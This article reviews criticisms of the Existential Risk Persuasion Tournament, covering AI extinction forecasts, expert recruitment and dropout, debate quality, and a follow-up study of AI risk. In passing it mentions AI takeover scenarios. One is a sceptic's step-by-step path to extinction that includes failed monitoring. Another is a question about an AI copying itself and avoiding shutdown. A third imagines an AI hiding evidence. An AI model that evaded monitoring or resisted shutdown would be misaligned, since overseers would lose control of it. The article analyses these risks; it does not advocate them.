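# Criticisms of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

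## What was the tournament, and why did its result draw criticism?

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) was a forecasting competition about the chance of human catastrophe and extinction by 2100. It ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) designed it and published the results in July 2023. Sign-up material used the name Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament.

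The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) recruited two groups that its *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023) describes as having distinctive claims to knowledge about humanity's future. Superforecasters have a record of accurate predictions, mostly on questions that resolved within about two years. The experts came from fields relevant to existential risk, and they count as domain experts when they answer questions in their own field (AI, biological, nuclear or climate risk). The tournament had 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. FRI's series page, *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, transposes the two figures, so the wrong version is still in circulation.

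In an interview published as *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), FRI's research director said the tournament was meant to give policy debates on these dangers a reference set of probabilities, which they had lacked. Karger acknowledged that both groups might be wrong. But with their forecasts available, he said, a critic can at least say they are more worried than the participants and point to what the participants missed.

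### How the tournament worked

The XPT had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. They then discussed the questions in teams made up only of superforecasters or only of experts. In the third stage, FRI merged teams from the two groups so that each side could try to persuade the other. Finally, participants read write-ups from other teams and entered their last forecasts, which closed on 31 October 2022. FRI awarded cash prizes for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts. For outcomes too distant to check, it used reciprocal scoring, which rewards forecasters for predicting other forecasters' answers.

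The tournament had about 60 questions, with outcomes due between 2024 and 2100. All participants had to answer the main questions on catastrophe and extinction, but most of the others were optional. Many of the optional questions were about smaller matters relevant to the large risks, such as the cost of training the most expensive AI system.

In the XPT, a catastrophe is an event that kills at least 10% of humanity within five years. There are few historical candidates. Scott Alexander, the blogger whose essay on the results became the best-known response, noted that the Mongol conquests and the Black Death each killed about 20% of the world's population, but over decades. FRI left climate change out of the catastrophe and extinction questions because climate experts expected its harms to build too slowly for a five-year window, and in pilot interviews they rated human extinction from it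 as extremely unlikely.

In the XPT, extinction means a fall in the human population below 5,000. One superforecaster later blamed this threshold for the low extinction forecasts, arguing that an AI would have to hunt down every nomad in the desert, every tribe in the Amazon and every billionaire in a New Zealand bunker to meet it. This superforecaster agreed with the experts' figure of about 3% for AI and thought that it could not be higher under this definition. The argument helps to explain why the extinction forecasts are so far below the catastrophe forecasts, but not why the two groups differed, since both answered the same question. The definition also excludes an outcome that many people who worry about AI have in mind, in which humans survive in large numbers but permanently lose control of their future.

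The median forecasts for 2100 were as follows.

| Event by 2100 | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction, any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Extinction from AI | about 3% | 0.38% |

The experts' estimates are roughly double the superforecasters' for catastrophe, six times as high for extinction and eight times as high for extinction from AI. Months of discussion did little to close these gaps. One participant remembered revising a few forecasts after talking with teammates, and seeing others do so, but noticed hardly any changes after the teams exchanged write-ups. In *Forecasting existential risks*, Karger (2023) said the project's most puzzling scientific question was why forecasters who were offered a reward for persuading one another had not converged after exchanging millions of words.

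The result mattered outside forecasting. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, gave FRI a $75,000 prize because it considered the XPT the best recent challenge to its view of AI. People who rated the danger much higher than the participants did had to either lower their estimates or find something wrong with the tournament, and Alexander tried to do both.

### Alexander's essay

Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, published "The Extinction Tournament" on 20 July 2023. In its opening, which accompanies the podcast version (Prophet, 2023), he described a plan to combine the experts' knowledge with the superforecasters' skill at prediction. He said the plan failed. The experts mostly predicted higher chances of doom than the superforecasters did, and discussion didn't change minds on either side. He put the chance of extinction from AI at about 33%,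 and summarised the tournament's estimates as ranging from 0.3% to 5%.

Alexander looked for explanations of the low numbers, first considering whether the participants were bad at forecasting. He tested this on questions where there is some historical guidance. *AI #21* (Mowshowitz, 2023), a weekly review of AI news, quotes his passage on non-engineered pathogens. The historical record suggests a major plague in about 25% of centuries, or a 20% chance between 2022 and 2100. The experts said 8% and the superforecasters 4%, and Alexander found both answers reasonable because medicine has improved. One participant pointed out that this question used a threshold of 1% of humanity, not 10%, so its numbers can't be compared directly with the other catastrophe forecasts. Both groups mostly extended the past rate when forecasting how often the World Health Organization would declare an emergency.

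Mowshowitz thought Alexander was too generous here, because the world's population is far larger than in most recorded centuries, conditions change faster, and modern science did less against Covid-19 than one might have hoped. Even if Alexander is right about the pathogens, the test shows only that the forecasters can handle a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. Extinction by AI has no base rate.

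Doubt that powerful AI will ever exist does not explain the numbers either. The superforecasters' median forecast was a 75% chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do what human minds can do, by 2100. The XPT left the ruling on whether AGI had arrived to the philosopher Nick Bostrom or, if he was unavailable, to a panel of five people who know his work well. When FRI asked the superforecasters to suppose that AGI would come by 2070, their estimate of extinction from AI rose only to 1%.

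Alexander gave more attention to timing. Participants made their forecasts before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023, and by July 2023 some of the forecasts already looked poor. The superforecasters' median for the most expensive AI training run by 2024 was $35 million, but GPT-4 cost $63 million to train, according to a leak. They expected an AI to pass a demanding version of the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a human in conversation, in 2060. The experts said 2045, and Alexander thought the 2030s more likely. The experts came out ahead on these two questions, but two questions are little evidence for ranking the groups. FRI later found, in *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), that the groups did about equally well across 38 near-term questions.

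To estimate how much the news might have changed the participants' minds, Alexander used a trend from Metaculus, a public forecasting site. Between summer 2022 and July 2023, its users raised their estimate of a global catastrophe from 30% to 38%, and of an AI catastrophe from 6% to 15%. If the superforecasters had moved in the same proportion, their estimate would have risen from 9% to 11% for any catastrophe and from about 2% to 5% for an AI catastrophe. But Alexander also gave a reason to doubt this explanation. He said the main lesson of the intervening year was that AGI might come sooner, and most participants had already expected it before 2100. Even the adjusted figures are far below his own 33%, which is for extinction, a far more extreme event than the death of a tenth of humanity.

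His other explanation, which does not depend on timing, is that many participants had never encountered the arguments about AI extinction before. He suggested this might be true even of some of the AI experts, if they worked on something like robot arms. Even a clever person might not absorb the subject in a couple of months of discussion that also covered many other questions. When he read the sceptics' reasons, he recognised arguments he had long since dismissed when other people made them, which made it harder for him to take the forecasts seriously. He held on to this explanation, but its weakness is that people on either side of a long dispute feel the same way about the other side's arguments, and one reader replied that they felt this way about Alexander's.

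### Must he defer?

None of this settled whether Alexander should defer to the tournament's forecasters, the question that troubled him most. He generally thinks that ordinary people should defer to experts, and he compared those who refuse with an airline passenger who wants to take over from the pilot and with people who deny the moon landings. He allows exceptions where experts have bad incentives or don't understand statistics and prediction. He wrote that the study "could have been deliberately designed to make me sweat", because neither exception seemed to apply. The XPT recruited people with a record of good prediction, put them together with specialists and paid them for accuracy.

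Alexander considered two ways of responding. On the "inside view", people consult their own judgement after hearing the evidence and report the resulting estimate. On the "outside view", they treat that judgement as one opinion among many and move towards the consensus of people who are at least as well qualified. He also described a compromise, which is to act on the outside view, as a good citizen would, but keep stating the inside view in public. This avoids double counting. If he lowered his published estimate because of the superforecasters, and they then took his lower number as independent support for theirs, their opinion would be counted twice. In the end he lowered his estimate, but only part of the way towards the tournament's range.

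Several readers objected to the comparison with the pilot. Airlines complete 30 to 40 million flights a year, and a failed landing is obvious. Nobody has a comparable record in forecasting human extinction. This weakens the case for deferring to the XPT participants, though it gives no reason to trust Alexander's number over theirs.

Mowshowitz would have moved "essentially not at all" in response to the tournament, which in his view had failed to produce serious thought about extinction. He also noted that the superforecasters thought AGI likely by 2100 yet seemed to expect a world much like the present one. He considered that picture incoherent and felt safe ignoring the risk estimates of anyone who held it. He had seen no question about the economy in 2100, but the tournament included one, and the result supports him. The superforecasters gave a median chance of 2.75% that economic growth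 would exceed 15% by 2100. The domain experts, however, gave 25%. They took the possibility of a transformed world seriously and still put extinction from AI at about 3%, less than a tenth of Alexander's figure. Discarding the superforecasters' estimates would therefore have left much of the disagreement with Alexander unexplained.

Other readers told Alexander that he should have moved further. A sceptical participant, who also took part in FRI's follow-up study on AI, gave the fullest argument for low numbers. The participant broke extinction into about twelve steps: AGI must arrive, something much more capable must follow, robotics must advance, governments must hand over power, monitoring must fail, and so on. If each step has a 90% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all twelve is 0.9¹², or about 28%. At 70% a step, it is 0.7¹², or about 1.4%. To reach 33%, Alexander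 would need to be about 91% sure of every step.

Modest disagreements can add up to an enormous one in this calculation, but the answer depends heavily on how many steps the story is divided into. Six steps at 70% each give 12%. The participant conceded that some steps may be nearly certain once others have occurred, and that disaster might come without all of them. Any route to disaster that skips a step raises the total probability.

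Readers who trusted the superforecasters also argued that people who fear a danger are more likely to make a career of studying it, and then depend on that work for their income. If so, even the experts' 3% is too high. The superforecasters may have a bias too, and owe part of their record to a habit of predicting that little will change. That habit works for most short-run questions but would fail for the kind of catastrophe the tournament covered.

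A more radical reply was that Alexander should give up the number altogether. One reader argued that a question can be forecast only if someone can imagine a fair way to judge the result, and the reader could imagine none for extinction by AI. Somebody would have to establish that fewer than 5,000 people had survived and that AI was the cause, perhaps while an AI tried to hide it. On this view, reciprocal scoring would not help, because agreement among forecasters cannot replace an outcome that nobody could verify. This is a strong objection to treating 0.38% as a measurement, but a weaker reason to have no estimate at all. Extinction could happen even if nobody were left to confirm it, and people deciding how much to spend on preventing it need some judgement of how likely it is. The objection also applies as much to Alexander's 33% as to the superforecasters' figure.

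## Were the right people recruited, and who dropped out?

Much of the dispute over the XPT's forecasts concerns who made them. FRI looked for experts by contacting organisations working on existential risk, university departments, and research labs in universities and companies, and by advertising on blogs and Twitter. More than 500 people expressed interest. Two analysts independently classified them by publication record and work history, and a third resolved disagreements after a group discussion. FRI then offered places to those it considered best qualified.

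Of the 80 experts, 32 worked on AI, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. The other 15 were "general" experts who study long-run risks to humanity. The experts ranged from well-published AI researchers at leading labs to graduate students with a background in synthetic biology. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent more than 200 hours on causes related to existential risk in the previous year, compared with 11% of the superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that about 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended an effective altruism meetup. Effective altruism is a movement that seeks the most effective ways to do good, and many of its members regard AI as a leading threat to humanity.

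Some critics thought these experts knew too little. Others thought FRI had recruited people who already believed in the danger.

### Did the experts know enough?

Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster who was more worried about AI than most superforecasters, wrote about the tournament on the forum LessWrong. The experts he met did not impress him, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning, the technique behind modern AI. FRI seemed to him to have chosen people because they had published something respectable on one of the risks. He expected them to do better than random guessing, but perhaps not by much.

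A software engineer who took part gave an account that fits this. The engineer applied after Alexander mentioned the tournament in an open thread, a general discussion post on *Astral Codex Ten*. They had no forecasting experience, so they hadn't expected a place and could only guess that FRI had classed them as an expert. They had worked with machine-learning systems for many years but didn't see how that made them a specialist in existential risk. FRI also accepted another reader who applied through the blog and claimed no relevant qualifications.

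The screening evidently let in some people who did not think of themselves as experts. It is hard to tell how many, because people who found the tournament through Alexander's blog were also the most likely to write about it there. The engineer thought the other participants they dealt with clearly belonged. One superforecaster reported having a doctorate in machine learning, so the knowledge McCluskey found lacking in the experts he met was not confined to people recruited for their expertise.

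One participant made a similar complaint about the superforecaster group, believing that FRI had wrongly placed them in it. They also remembered a teammate who held that humanity could not die out unless God decided to end the world. The participant was unsure how FRI had classified them, and the claim is unconfirmed.

A few misplaced people would barely change the median. Removing four AI experts from the same end of a ranked list of 32 moves the median by only two places. The software engineer's forecast of extinction from AI was 3%, about the same as the expert median, so including it made no difference. A generally low standard of expertise would matter more, but the direction of the error depends on what better experts would have said. If many of the AI experts had never encountered the arguments about extinction, as Alexander suspected, they probably answered much as the superforecasters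 did, and the expert median is too low.

A participant who was sceptical about AI risk agreed with McCluskey that knowledge was shallow, but saw the problem on the opposite side of the debate. In this participant's experience, most of the people worried about AI understood machine learning only superficially and had not engaged with the technical objections to their view. If that is right, better experts might have given lower estimates of the risk.

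The Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts were as accurate on the 38 near-term questions as people chosen for their accuracy. That is difficult to reconcile with the harshest version of the complaint, that the experts were barely better than guessers, but it doesn't show that they had any special insight into extinction.

### Had the experts already made up their minds?

Some of Alexander's readers made the opposite criticism, that people who fear a danger are more likely to study it. Another reader suggested that, even without prior fear or a financial motive, someone who knows a hundred things about a system, ten of which could go badly wrong, will find disaster easier to imagine than someone who knows only the outline. Either process would raise the expert median.

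Some evidence for this comes from *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the version of the results that FRI's researchers published in a journal. Strong proponents of AI risk made particularly extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future. They also overestimated how high other people's long-range forecasts of AI risk would be. The researchers saw this as consistent with people searching for evidence that confirms their views when their forecasts are unlikely to embarrass them soon. One would also expect people whose colleagues mostly share their concern to overestimate how concerned others are.

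But bias towards one's own field can't be the whole explanation. FRI found that participants who gave high estimates for AI risk also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risks. An expert who only exaggerated the importance of their own subject would give a high estimate for that subject and ordinary estimates for the rest. The correlation seems to reflect a more general difference in how fragile people think the world is.

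The experts also did not simply repeat what effective altruists believed. The nuclear experts' median for extinction from nuclear war by 2100 was 0.55%, about seven times the superforecasters' 0.074%. Toby Ord, a philosopher whose book *The Precipice* is influential in the movement, had put the existential risk from nuclear war over the next century at 0.1%, and existential risk includes more than extinction. The comparison is weakened, though, because the 42% who had attended an effective altruism meetup were a share of all 80 experts, and the share among the 12 nuclear experts may have been quite different.

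### Who left

Experts dropped out at a much higher rate than superforecasters. A reader on the Effective Altruism Forum cited rates of 51% and 19%, and comparing the number who started with the number who completed all four stages confirms them. *Deep Analysis* quotes the completion numbers from the journal article. The AI model Claude wrote this comparison of the paper's two versions for The Unjournal, a group that commissions public evaluations of research.

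| Group | Started | Finished | Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 80 | 39 | 51% |
| Superforecasters | 89 | 72 | 19% |
| All participants | 169 | 111 | 34% |

Experts made up nearly half of the tournament's participants at the start and about a third at the end. If the AI experts left at the same rate as the other experts, about 16 of the 32 remained.

Dropout could shift the results even if nobody changed their mind. Suppose nine experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 1.5%, 2%, 4%, 6%, 10% and 20%, giving a median of 2%. The three with the lowest estimates are sceptics who leave because they find the exercise pointless, and the expert who said 10% leaves too. The median of the remaining five is 4%.

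Now suppose nine superforecasters said 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 5%, and only the two with the lowest forecasts quit. The group's median rises from 0.4% to 0.5%. Sceptics were more likely to quit in both groups, but the experts' median has gone from five times the superforecasters' median to eight times, because more of the experts left. If the worried experts had quit instead, the gap would have shrunk. If people had left at random, the medians would have become less stable without moving in any particular direction.

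The one account of a sceptic leaving concerns the *Astral Codex Ten* reader who claimed no qualifications. This reader doubted the whole idea of existential risk and grew tired of rewording the same doubt for slightly different questions. They also felt pressure from the questions to treat the danger as substantial. They did little in the second stage and asked FRI to withdraw them. If many experts left for such reasons, dropout raised the expert median. But worried experts with demanding jobs might have been just as likely to leave.

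How much dropout matters depends on whose forecasts FRI counted. According to *Deep Analysis*, the journal article includes forecasts from people who later left, in the analyses where they are relevant. That reduces the risk of bias, since a sceptic who quit after the first stage had already given a forecast. Because few participants changed their minds, an early forecast is also a reasonable guide to what a leaver would have said at the end. Comparing the first forecasts of people who left with those of people who stayed would therefore be a fairly good test for bias. *Deep Analysis* found no formal analysis of dropout bias in the journal article, which covers dropout in less detail than the original working paper. In the working paper, FRI acknowledged the overall dropout rate of 34% and described the project as time-consuming.

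### The openness hypothesis

A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that the experts who stayed in the tournament might be unusually open to unorthodox ideas. Superforecasters are used to spending their spare time on forecasting tournaments, but for an expert without that habit, signing up to debate human extinction with strangers is unusual. The commenter took the 51% dropout as a sign that many experts had second thoughts. Those who stayed would then be more inclined than other experts to accept arguments for extinction from AI, and the expert median would be higher than what experts in general believe.

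The commenter proposed two ways of testing this. One was to give every participant a "Big Five" personality test, which includes a measure of openness to experience. The commenter expected experts to score higher on openness than superforecasters, with a larger difference between people worried about AI and sceptics. They also expected the worried group to score higher on neuroticism, which they associated with a general sense that the world is dangerous.

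The other test was to recruit a third group with similar demands on their time but no connection to the subject, such as academics and doctoral students in other fields at American universities. If the people in this group who agreed to take part also gave high estimates, willingness to join such a tournament would explain the experts' estimates better than expertise does. This is the better test because it separates willingness to join from expertise, which the XPT combined. A personality test could show that open people give higher estimates, but not whether they are wrong to do so.

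High dropout alone is weak evidence for the hypothesis, since experts may have been busier. One participant who stayed to the end gave three ordinary reasons: they had made a commitment, they believed the world needs more forecasting, and they wanted the money. The participant thought the first reason reflected conscientiousness, another of the Big Five personality traits.

### FRI's replies and the outside evaluations

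FRI wrote in an appendix that the experts who signed up could not be called representative of experts in their fields. The critic who proposed the openness hypothesis objected that FRI had not discussed the specific ways in which these experts might differ from their peers, and predicted that most people would forget the caveat. In the interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger suggested that experts might be biased towards overestimating the risks and that superforecasters might not know enough about them.

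FRI's follow-up study on AI partly tests the complaint that the XPT's experts were weak. A sceptic who took part in both projects thought the second had better experts, yet the two sides still hardly moved towards each other. FRI chose those participants for their opposed views, so the study can't show what a better panel of experts would say on average. It does suggest that poor recruitment was not the main reason XPT participants failed to agree.

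The Unjournal published two evaluations of the working paper within a few days of each other, *Evaluation 1 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024) and *Evaluation 2 of “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2024). According to *Deep Analysis*, the evaluation package raised the choice of experts and the bias from dropout as questions to examine, and criticized the statistics more directly. The criticisms were that the confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly, that the paper lacked formal statistical inference and measures of dependence, and that its methods of combining forecasts were inappropriate.

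The complaint about confidence intervals bears directly on recruitment, because the method FRI used to calculate them cannot detect bias in who signed up or who stayed. FRI used bootstrapping, in which a computer draws many new samples from the existing participants, allowing repeats, and records how much the median varies. Since every new sample comes from the same participants, the interval shows only how far the median might move with another draw of similar people. For extinction from any cause, the upper end of the superforecasters' interval was only about twice the lower end, which looks precise for such a question. Rounding can make the interval narrower still, because if many people answer 1%, most of the new samples will have a median of 1%.

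The usual version of the method also treats each participant as an independent source of information, but participants in the XPT could see one another's forecasts. One biology expert admitted going along with everyone else on the AI questions because they had little to contribute. FRI reports domain experts' forecasts separately, so that person isn't included in the AI experts' median, but the AI experts saw one another's forecasts too.

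The journal version left most of this unchanged. According to *Deep Analysis*, Karger and colleagues still describe the selection of experts in the same way and report medians with bootstrapped intervals. They added a package of data and code, and a discussion of the Delphi method, in which experts revise their opinions anonymously over several rounds. They had not replied in writing to the evaluations. The Unjournal cautioned that Claude or the evaluators might be mistaken, or that the missing changes might not have been warranted.

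In November 2025, FRI launched the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which has 339 members, more than ten times the number of AI experts in the XPT. Its size makes the median less sensitive to a few badly chosen people, but it does not remove the problem of selection, because experts still decide whether to join and members can drop out between surveys. LEAP also covers only AI, so it cannot show whether the XPT's 12 nuclear and 12 biological experts were typical of their fields.

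## How much effort did participants make, and did they really debate?

Participants could finish the XPT without arguing much. FRI required some forum activity while they were in their first teams but, according to one participant, not after the superforecasters and experts merged. By then, they had been taking part for months. If debate had mostly stopped by that point, the lack of agreement doesn't show that neither side had persuasive arguments.

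### McCluskey's account

McCluskey's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2023), the LessWrong post that also criticised the experts, gives the most detailed description of the debates. He thought the first round of discussion was probably of some use, but that there was little left to gain after a couple of weeks. The persuasion stages lasted nearly three months. Towards the end, participants spent a fair amount of time working on their team's write-up and then reading the other teams' write-ups, which rarely contained anything important that his own team had missed.

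McCluskey thought 59 questions were far too many. FRI asked each participant to concentrate on at least 15 assigned questions and encouraged them to look at more. McCluskey would have preferred to spend the time on the points that mattered most for extinction, such as when AGI would become dangerous if its aims did not match human ones, and how suddenly AI would go from human to superhuman ability. Participants also had to work through many pages of the website to find new comments, and some who had entered things in the wrong order had forecasts that their teammates couldn't see.

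Many of the superforecasters McCluskey met suspected that recent progress in AI was the kind of hype that had ended in disappointment before. They remembered other technologies, such as the internet, that had done less for economic growth than people predicted. McCluskey found no way to get them to look closely enough to see why he disagreed. He partly blamed his own lack of preparation. He had spent so much time on LessWrong that he had almost forgotten that intelligent people held their view, and in 2022 he had little evidence against it that he could put into words.

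McCluskey's main success was with a forecaster who thought it was a great mystery how an AI could understand causality. McCluskey pointed him to Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for mathematical methods of reasoning about cause and effect, and the forecaster began to think the problem might be solvable. McCluskey suspected that the forecaster had other doubts of this kind that never came up.

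The forecaster later identified himself in the comments on Alexander's essay, and the suspicion seems to have been right. He was the sceptic who divided extinction into about twelve steps, none of them about causality. His arithmetic also shows why winning one argument achieved so little. Someone who gives each of twelve steps a 70% chance, and then becomes certain of one, raises the total only from 1.4% to 2%. Another reader thought he had conceded too easily even on causality. Pearl's methods can calculate the effect of a cause once someone has assumed which things influence which, but this reader said that learning that structure from raw data is still an unsolved problem.

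McCluskey also thought the superforecasters had an advantage in numbers. In all, 88 superforecasters, 27 AI experts and 44 other experts answered the question on extinction from AI. Only two AI experts answered an optional question about the most computing power used in an AI experiment, compared with 33 superforecasters. He guessed that being outnumbered put mild peer pressure on the AI experts, and that the superforecasters were also more persuasive because they had more practice at turning general knowledge into probabilities.

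The changes in the forecasts are consistent with this. The AI experts and the superforecasters ended somewhat closer together on AI risk even though the superforecasters had become more sceptical, so the experts must have lowered their forecasts by more. The experts also cut their forecast for the cost of the largest AI experiment from $10 billion to $180 million. McCluskey's median for 2030 was $12 billion. By July 2023 he had seen an estimate of up to $150 million for a single model that Anthropic was planning, already more than the $100 million that participants sceptical of AI risk expected in 2030. On this question, participants may have converged because the debate persuaded the experts to give up a better forecast.

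McCluskey's most surprising change of mind came after someone pointed out that an alien invasion would be a risk not caused by humans. After a long delay, FRI confirmed that it would count, and he raised his estimate of extinction from such risks by 2100 from 0.01% to 2%. An expert who replied to his post remembered persuading quite a few people to raise their estimates by mentioning things they hadn't thought of and clearing up misreadings of the questions, though without much effect overall. So participants could change their minds when they heard something new. If the case for AI risk was new to many superforecasters, as Alexander suspected, they either never considered it properly or were not convinced by it.

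### What other participants saw

Some participants described teams in which arguments were unlikely to get a proper hearing. The participant who believed that FRI had wrongly classed them as a superforecaster said only about a third of their group joined the discussion. In another group, participation fell sharply after the first round, until only about 20% were still discussing and many questions had answers from just two or three people. The software engineer who applied through Alexander's blog spent hours on research at first but then began to procrastinate. The engineer said the team had some good debates, but that they fell far short of what would have been possible with everyone in a conference room for a weekend.

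The work was also slow. According to an old note, one participant spent about 90 minutes on a first forecast for a single pandemic question. At that rate, 15 assigned questions would take more than 22 hours before any discussion began. Teammates often took over a week to comment, and by then the participant had forgotten the subject and had to rely on notes. Other people's notes were hard to follow and often seemed hasty. The participant never felt any connection with the team of about a dozen mostly anonymous usernames, and thought teams of three to five would have been more engaging.

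Damien Laird, another participant, wondered whether comment threads could have worked for such complicated subjects. He had often had conversations in which both people learned something and changed their beliefs, but perhaps never in a thread where people reply hours or days apart. He kept wanting to set up calls, though he accepted that they would have been hard to organise and made the exchanges much harder for FRI to analyse.

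One biology expert rated the risk of biological catastrophe higher than the superforecasters did, because advances in synthetic biology had opened up new ways of killing large numbers of people. The expert could not convince them, partly because a rule against sharing dangerous information prevented a full explanation. More effort would not have solved this problem. The superforecasters could not check evidence they weren't allowed to see, so it was reasonable for them not to give it full weight.

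Other participants had a better experience. One superforecaster said that several teammates wrote detailed, well-supported reasons for their forecasts and that most of the others made an acceptable effort. The team discussed AI a lot, including ways it might cause extinction, and FRI gave participants risk estimates from Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky, who has written at length about the dangers of AI, but this didn't change people's minds. The superforecaster doubted that many minds had changed on nuclear weapons or natural pathogens either, since nearly everyone had the same basic information.

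The participant who complained that those who worry about AI have only a superficial grasp of machine learning also blamed the format. This participant thought the XPT worked well enough when people disagreed about how large a risk was, but not on AI, where they disagreed about fundamentals.

A small minority of participants volunteered all these accounts, many of them in comments under an essay critical of the result, about nine months after the tournament ended. The teams worked separately, so nobody saw more than a fraction of the debate. The figures of a third and 20% are therefore rough impressions of two groups and can't be used to estimate participation across the XPT. Several people agreed that there had been too many questions, but some of them had just read McCluskey's complaint about it, so their opinions are not fully independent. The accounts are enough to establish that discussion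 nearly died out in some teams and was lively in others. The person who reported the 20% figure noticed the same unevenness when reading other groups' answers.

### Did more effort change minds?

If participants failed to agree mainly because they made too little effort, those who made the most effort should have changed their minds most. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that few of even the most active participants changed their minds. This is better evidence than the recollections, because it covers the whole tournament. But it isn't conclusive, because someone who posts often in a nearly empty forum has nobody to debate with, and people with firm opinions may be the ones who post most.

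The participant who described the lack of a posting requirement thought bias was a bigger problem, and that experts overrated the risks while superforecasters underrated them. They also wondered whether months in separate teams had made people stubborn about their own side's position.

A better test would give people fewer questions, more time and opponents who answer. FRI ran a follow-up study of this kind on AI in April and May 2023, before it had published the XPT results. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024), describe it as an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find out why. One aim was to test the complaint that XPT participants had not engaged with one another, and the paper quotes Laird's observation that comments and messages became less frequent as the tournament went on.

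The study had 22 participants. The 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, had taken part in the XPT and put the risk of extinction from AI below 1%. FRI chose them for the quality of their reasoning and their willingness to cooperate. The other 11 were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, whom FRI expected to put the risk above 10%. FRI began recruiting this group from recommendations by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project.

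FRI paid participants by the hour. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31. The sceptics read a series of essays by Karnofsky, and most of them attended question sessions with specialists, including one from the AI company DeepMind. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side, usually with a moderator, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant either extinction or a permanent collapse that left the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years.

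The median answers were as follows.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, last forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills over 60% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
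| Year AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm to humanity from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

The gap on the main question shrank from about 25 percentage points to 20, but probably little of this was due to persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs. Three of the six said they did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously after the release of GPT-4. Another had learned more about how often other species died out after humans appeared, possibly from the debate. Among the sceptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another corrected a typing error.

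Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the remaining gap. At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side, and people's summaries of their opponents' case mostly matched what the opponents had written. Rosenberg and colleagues call this moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other. Some participants still complained that the other side had misunderstood them, and people can list an argument without having thought it through. But it is hard to argue that these sceptics had never encountered the case for AI risk.

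The study shows that serious effort does not always end this disagreement, but it does not show that the XPT would have had the same result if everyone had tried harder. The sceptics had already taken part in one long tournament and still thought the risk very low, so they were probably harder to persuade than the average superforecaster. People who had paid little attention in the XPT might have changed their forecasts more if they had put in 80 hours.

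### What they disagreed about

The answers in the table rule out some simple explanations for the dispute. The sceptics expected very capable AI. The groups were also far apart on the chance that AI would kill most of humanity, so the dispute did not depend mainly on whether a few thousand people would survive in remote places. The superforecaster who blamed the XPT's extinction threshold had argued that it did.

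The two groups disagreed mainly about timing. They gave similar chances of severe harm over the next thousand years. Severe harm included large falls in population or wellbeing as well as extinction. But the concerned group expected most of the danger before 2100, while the sceptics spread it over the whole period. They also disagreed about how often AI systems would develop goals that might lead to human extinction, how hard it would be for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

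These differences rested on more general beliefs about how the world works. The sceptics started by assuming that it usually changes slowly. The concerned group started from the extinction of large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. They were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see dangerous behaviour demonstrated. People are unlikely to settle these disagreements while also answering dozens of questions on other subjects.

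FRI also asked participants to look for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts the most. Participants came up with about 250 ideas, and FRI tested 33 of them as quick forecasts. FRI also considered suggestions that AI experts had made for Conditional Trees, another FRI project (2024). In that project, FRI tried to find a few informative questions instead of dozens of loosely related ones, which was close to what McCluskey had wanted from the XPT.

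A useful crux needs a realistic chance of changing someone's mind. Suppose a concerned participant puts the risk of a catastrophe at 25% and thinks some reassuring event has a 20% chance of happening by 2030. Their estimate will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't, which averages out to the original 25% (0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7%). At least half the participants in each group had a question roughly this informative. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that such a question is only 5–10% as informative as being told whether the catastrophe will happen.

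One of the best questions for bringing the groups together was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI for dangerous abilities, or a similar body would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down. Participants' own forecasts implied that the answer would reduce the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. Another informative question for both groups was whether their own peers would change their minds about AI risk. The researchers thought this was probably because a change of mind by people the participants trusted would signal important new evidence.

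The same averaging limits how likely a sceptic can expect a large change of mind to be. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently expect more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because 10% of 1% is 0.1%. In the XPT, a superforecaster at the group's median of 0.38% for extinction from AI could have expected at most about a 13% chance of being persuaded to adopt the experts' 3%. Given their own forecasts, the superforecasters should have expected that most of their group would not adopt the experts' view by the end of the tournament, even if everyone had debated as hard as FRI hoped.

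## Can forecasts about 2100 be rewarded, and does short-run skill carry over?

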